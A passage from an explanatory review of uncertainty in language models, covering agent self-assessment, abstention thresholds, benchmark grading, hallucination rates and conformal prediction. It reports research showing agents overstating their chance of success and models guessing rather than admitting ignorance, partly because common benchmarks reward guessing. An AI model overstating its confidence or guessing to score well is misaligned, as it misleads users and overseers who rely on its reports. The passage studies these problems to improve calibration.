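- **Underspecification uncertainty** comes from what the user has left out, either about the task or about its context. With t for a possible task, the distribution of replies is P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt, so a model can be unsure of its reply although it could do every one of the tasks.
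- **Interactive learning** means choosing follow-up questions that the user can answer and that are worth the interruption.
- **Output uncertainty** means telling the user which answers remain possible, why, and what would settle the matter, rather than giving only a number.

Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the older terms remain useful in training, for example when choosing which data to collect, and that a number is better when another program must act on it. The contradictions are real, but a developer can avoid many of them by stating what is fixed and which actions are available. Their stronger argument is that an agent needs information about what would reduce its uncertainty, which neither label provides.

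### Agents' confidence in their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. It could read the code but not run it.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
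|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made beforehand gave a slightly better ranking than estimates made after seeing the finished work, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. During the work, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell somewhat more on tasks that succeeded (by 46 points) than on tasks that failed (by 38), so the drop was not a sign of failure.

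Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt merely lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Adjusting the original estimates with a fitted curve brought the ECE down to 0.01, but their AUROC was 0.58, so they were still little help in identifying which tasks had failed. These models are no longer the strongest, and a reviewer that could run tests might do much better.

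Lin and colleagues measured calibration at several points during runs of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Pooling all the points also hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, if an agent always reports 60% confidence, and 80% of the runs it rates early succeed but only 40% of those it rates late, the pooled success rate is 60% and the ECE is zero.

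Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that audited patient records and stated a confidence, which determined which cases went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. If reviewers never made mistakes, checking about 13% of cases at random would raise either agent's expected accuracy to 76%. The higher review rates therefore probably reflect a margin for statistical error or reviewers' mistakes, as well as poor confidence estimates.

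## Turning a score into a decision

A system that is unsure can answer anyway, decline, look up the answer or ask the user. The best choice depends on where the uncertainty comes from and how serious a mistake would be.

### Answering, searching and asking

Suppose a museum runs a chatbot about the English Civil War. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4. Declining to answer loses 0.5, because a member of staff has to step in. Searching deducts 0.1 and asking the user a question deducts 0.2. The table gives the expected value of each action for three questions. For each question, the model's most probable answer has a probability of 0.6.

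| Question | Answer at once | Look it up | Ask the user | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commanded the New Model Army at Naseby? | −1.0 | 0.65 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Which side fought for the king in that war? | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Name one of the two main factions. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.5 |

The first row assumes that a search raises the chance of a right answer to 95%. In the second, the model can answer correctly for either war but assigns only a 60% chance to the one the user means, so searching an encyclopedia doesn't help. In the third, the remaining 40% is the probability of the other faction, which is also a right answer.

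The same probability of 0.6 therefore calls for three different actions. To choose between them, a system must also estimate whether the question is ambiguous and whether it has several right answers. Such estimates are still weak, as the results of Staliūnaitė and colleagues' ambiguity classifier show. Real models also tend to settle on one reading of a vague question, so the probability in the second row would often be well above 0.6, and the chatbot would answer about the wrong war.

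Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs*, give a theoretical reason for a model to ask the user clarifying questions. They show that a model that learns without interaction cannot reduce its calibration error below a certain level, and they found that interaction reduced the error in practice. Their method uses calibration error to choose which question to ask.

### Setting the threshold

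When the only choice is between answering and declining, the costs determine the threshold. Let b be the value of a right answer, c the cost of a wrong one and s the cost of silence. An answer with a chance p of being right has an expected value of pb − (1 − p)c, and declining has a value of −s. Answering is better when

p > (c − s) / (b + c).

For the museum, the threshold is (4 − 0.5) / (1 + 4), or 0.7. It would be 0.8 with no penalty for silence, and 0.4 with a penalty of 2 points. Having a search engine also changes the threshold. If a search has a value of 0.65, as in the first row of the table, answering from memory is better only when 5p − 4 > 0.65, which requires a confidence above 0.93.

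The formula assumes calibrated confidence. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 0.85 to another 100, of which 60 are right. With a threshold of 0.7, the chatbot gives all 200 answers and loses 100 points. If it gives only those at 0.95, it breaks even on them and loses 50 points by declining the rest. The best cut-off for this model is therefore between 0.85 and 0.95. A developer can find it without calibrating the scores, by trying each cut-off on labelled questions and adding up the points. This is the same as reading a risk–coverage curve with points assigned to each outcome.

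### Why most tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because the tests that developers care about reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the formula above, c and s are then both zero, so the threshold is zero, and guessing gives a higher expected score than "I don't know" at any confidence above zero.

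Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. The first leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses at random on those 30, gets 7.5 of them right on average, and scores 77.5. The second ranks higher even though it gives an average of 22.5 wrong answers and the first gives none.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. Answering then pays when

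p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The article prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.) With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses falls from 77.5 points to 10, while the cautious one stays at 70.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. India's JEE entrance exam does it, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model and a bold one each do best under some penalty, and there is no way to say which is better. With a stated threshold t, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right exceeds t. They also want the penalties in the leading benchmarks instead of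 in separate tests of hallucination. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains a falsehood.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that grading makes hallucination persist is harder to establish, because it depends on how far developers train their models towards these benchmarks. The overconfidence that often follows reinforcement learning is consistent with the claim. Penalties for wrong answers also have a limit, because a model that is 98% sure of a falsehood will state it at any of the thresholds above.

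### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore covers only questions that the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of these that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In October 2026 the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The GPT and Claude models ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

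OpenAI's progress has been uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on an earlier version of the test. Astra scored 50% on the current version, so its successor guesses more often.

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The rest of the table can be calculated from the firm's figures. The last column shows the result of deducting nine points for each wrong answer.

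| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | about −30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | about 30 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score even though its hallucination rate is well over 50%, because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left to guess at. The net score sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. For a user who needs 90% confidence, the penalty is higher and Argon comes first. A model told about the higher penalty might decline more often, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the confidence threshold.

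A low rate also doesn't prove that a model is knowledgeable, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. A high rate doesn't show whether a model detected its uncertainty and answered anyway, or was confidently wrong. The effort setting matters too. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

Some leaderboards have begun to give models credit for declining to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's main index gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination a separate weight of 5%. Under these weights, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly and declines the rest would raise its expected score by answering one more question only if it had at least about a 77% chance of being right.

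### Split conformal prediction

A threshold based on costs depends on calibrated confidence or on trial and error. Conformal prediction instead guarantees an error rate, and it does so for any score, however poor. In place of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. The split version has four steps:

1. Set aside n questions with known answers that played no part in training the model or the score.
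2. For each one, compute how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, for example one minus the probability the model gives it.
3. Sort these scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error target. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 questions and an error target of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If a model gives Fairfax 0.6, Cromwell 0.3 and Manchester 0.1 as the commander at Naseby, the set contains Fairfax and Cromwell. If it gives one name 0.97, the set contains only that name. A system could show the answer when the set contains only one, and look it up otherwise.

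If the new question and the 99 old ones all come from the same source, the new question's right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the right answers are ranked by score. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case its score is at or below the cut-off, so the set includes it.

This argument holds even if the model is poor. But a poor model produces large sets, because it often gives right answers low probabilities and the cut-off then has to let in many wrong ones. The number of questions also limits how low the target can be. With fewer than 99 questions, a target of 1% puts the cut-off beyond the last score, so the system has to keep every possible answer.

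### Extending it to generated text

A language model can write endlessly many answers, so a program cannot check each one against a cut-off. In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2024), Victor Quach and colleagues build the set by sampling. The program draws answers one at a time, discards low-quality answers and those too similar to earlier ones, and stops when it judges the set good enough. The researchers use labelled questions to set how strict each rule must be for the set to contain at least one acceptable answer as often as promised. In tests on trivia, news summaries and radiology reports, the method reached many of the target rates with a limited number of samples. It cannot build a set with an acceptable answer if the model never produces one.

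A reader who wants one biography has little use for a set of ten, so Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), keep a single text and remove its doubtful claims. Suppose a biography makes four claims, with confidences of 0.95, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the one at 0.6 is false. Deleting every claim at or below 0.6 leaves only true claims, and no lower cut-off does, so the text scores 0.6. A text without false claims scores 0. With 99 scored texts and a target error rate of 10%, the cut-off is again the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.75, the program deletes every claim at or below 0.75 from each new text, and in at least 90% of texts all the remaining claims are true.

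In their tests on biographies, factual questions and mathematics, this method gave guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. But the program also deletes true claims, such as the one at 0.5 in the example, and an empty text counts as correct. Confident errors are the biggest problem. If 12 of the 99 texts contain a false claim with the highest possible confidence, the 90th score is that maximum, and the program has to delete everything.

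Later methods try to lose less:

- John Cherian and colleagues (2024) train the confidence score to preserve more claims, and let the promised rate drop for questions where keeping it would delete too much.
- Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to reasoning, where a step is worthless without the steps it relies on. They keep or delete connected steps together. On mathematics problems they reached 90% correctness by this stricter standard and kept at least 80% of the claims.
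- Zhengping Jiang and colleagues (2025) make doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. A program might replace "He died in November 1671" with "He died in the 1670s".

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over questions. If a system is always right on the easy 80% of questions and right half the time on the others, it meets the target exactly, but a user with a hard question has only an even chance of getting a right answer. Similarly, sets with a single answer can be wrong more than 10% of the time if larger sets are wrong less often.

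The 90% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 questions, the true rate for a particular set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky developer may get 84% instead of 90%. With 999 questions, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

Above all, new questions have to resemble the calibration questions. A cut-off fitted to visitors' questions about the Civil War comes with no guarantee for questions about the Napoleonic Wars, or for Civil War questions once schoolchildren start using the chatbot. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) note that the guarantees usually fail under such a shift and call for methods to be tested under it. Of the 19 methods they examined that learn from labelled data, conformal or not, only 10 came with such a test.

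### What people do with displayed confidence

Devic and colleagues reviewed 40 methods for estimating uncertainty and found little evidence that they help users decide when to trust a model, although many articles on uncertainty estimates promise this. Of the 22 benchmarks used in at least two of the articles, 17 test factual or commonsense questions, but only 6.3% of queries in one large collection of real chats ask for facts. Only two benchmarks had realistic questions drawn from an actual use and were hard for people, and none involved decisions with serious consequences. Only one, AmbigQA, was designed to include aleatoric uncertainty.

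Devic and colleagues also doubt that better calibration leads to better decisions. In an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), people did better with advice whose confidence was uncalibrated than with calibrated advice. Most of this research concerns classical prediction models, so the result may not apply to language models. Starting with cheap benchmarks and leaving studies with people for later might allow quick progress, but Devic and colleagues argue that a field can spend years improving the wrong metric this way. They point to research on explaining AI decisions, where explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse.

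Users may not agree on what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. In a survey of 1,000 American users, searching online was the most common way of checking an answer, and asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common.

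Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a list of sources, another such indicator, or nothing. People rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

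Before people knew whether an answer was right, the indicators had small effects. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and of those marked as low confidence at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also received ratings of 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Once people knew whether the answer was right, correctness had a very large effect on their trust, and the type of indicator no longer made a measurable difference.

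Trust fell more after a wrong answer with high confidence than after one with low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be safer. Part of the extra fall may have occurred because high confidence had raised the first ratings.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similarly modest effect on people's confidence in their own decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their confidence averaged about 5.9 when the AI system was certain and 5.6 when it was not. It made no difference whether the system explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing.

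The effect vanished in the large experiment, but that is less discouraging than it sounds, because an indicator adds nothing once people know the answer. A more serious limit of the design is that Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so their indicators contained no information about correctness and could not have improved anyone's judgment. They also measured impressions rather than decisions. An experiment to test whether a good estimate helps would need indicators that track correctness. It would also need the comparison that Devic and colleagues propose, between people who get advice with an uncertainty estimate, people who get the advice alone, and people who get no advice.
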